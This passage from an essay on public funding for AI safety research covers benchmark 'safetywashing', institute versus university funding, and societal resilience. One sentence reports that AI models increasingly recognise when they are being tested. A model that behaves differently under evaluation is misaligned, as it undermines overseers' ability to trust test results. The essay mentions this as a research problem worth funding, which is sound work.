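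More research is the wrong remedy for some problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. In such cases, a law that requires a company to test its product or pay for the damage can do more than a grant for a better test. Public money is still useful for writing the test, because companies shouldn't write the tests their own products have to pass.

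### Does better AI make the research unnecessary?

Some safety problems shrink as models improve, even if nobody works on them directly. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined many models' results on ordinary tests of ability into one capability score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely. A team can therefore report progress on such a benchmark just by using a more capable model, and an agency that pays for higher scores may be buying what companies would have supplied anyway.

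The finding is a good reason to ask applicants how their measure of success relates to general ability, but a weaker reason to abandon a subject. A correlation among past models may not hold for the next one, and UK AISI's persuasion study found that a newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive but less accurate. A problem that will disappear in three years can still hurt people in the meantime. Some problems, such as models recognising when they are being tested, get worse as models become more able.

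Research can also advance AI capabilities more than its funders intended. One respondent to the IAPS survey worried that work in the top-ranked area, predicting which abilities will emerge, could help companies build more capable models. The respondent suggested supporting independent and academic researchers to work with cutting-edge models. That might change who chooses the research questions, but companies could still use any prediction method that was published.

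### Universities, institutes and the rest of society

Others accept the need for public money but would give most of it to government institutes. An institute can negotiate access, keep a permanent staff and start work without a seven-month competition. Britain seems to be moving this way, since the announcement of new money for UK AISI in October didn't mention outside grants.

This argument is persuasive for urgent tests of new models, but much less so for work like conformal prediction, which began in the 1990s and became useful for language models about 25 years later. An institute that answers to ministers would have struggled to defend such a project for that long. Universities also employ economists, doctors and statisticians whom an AI institute would never hire full-time. An agency that funds both the institute and universities can have the institute test whether a model fails and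 ask academics to work out why similar models keep failing.

A different objection is that too much of the money goes to work on AI models and too little to helping society cope with them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the most neglected defence against AI risks is societal resilience, which means limiting the damage when prevention fails. Examples in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* include patching vulnerable software faster, reporting serious incidents to a shared system, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

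The IAPS ranking can't show whether they are right, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately surveyed only technical work on models and their immediate surroundings. British spending is some evidence against neglect. In the October 2026 package, biosecurity and the search for weaknesses in national infrastructure together got nearly twice as much as UK AISI. But not all of that money is for protection against AI, and one country's budget is weak evidence about the rest of the world.

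Much resilience work lies outside research on reliability, but the two overlap wherever people depend on an AI system. A hospital that uses a triage tool needs to know how quickly its nurses would notice if the tool started to fail, and whether they could still sort patients without it. A university team could study both questions by simulating a few failures, without access to the model, and the tool's seller has little reason to pay for the study.
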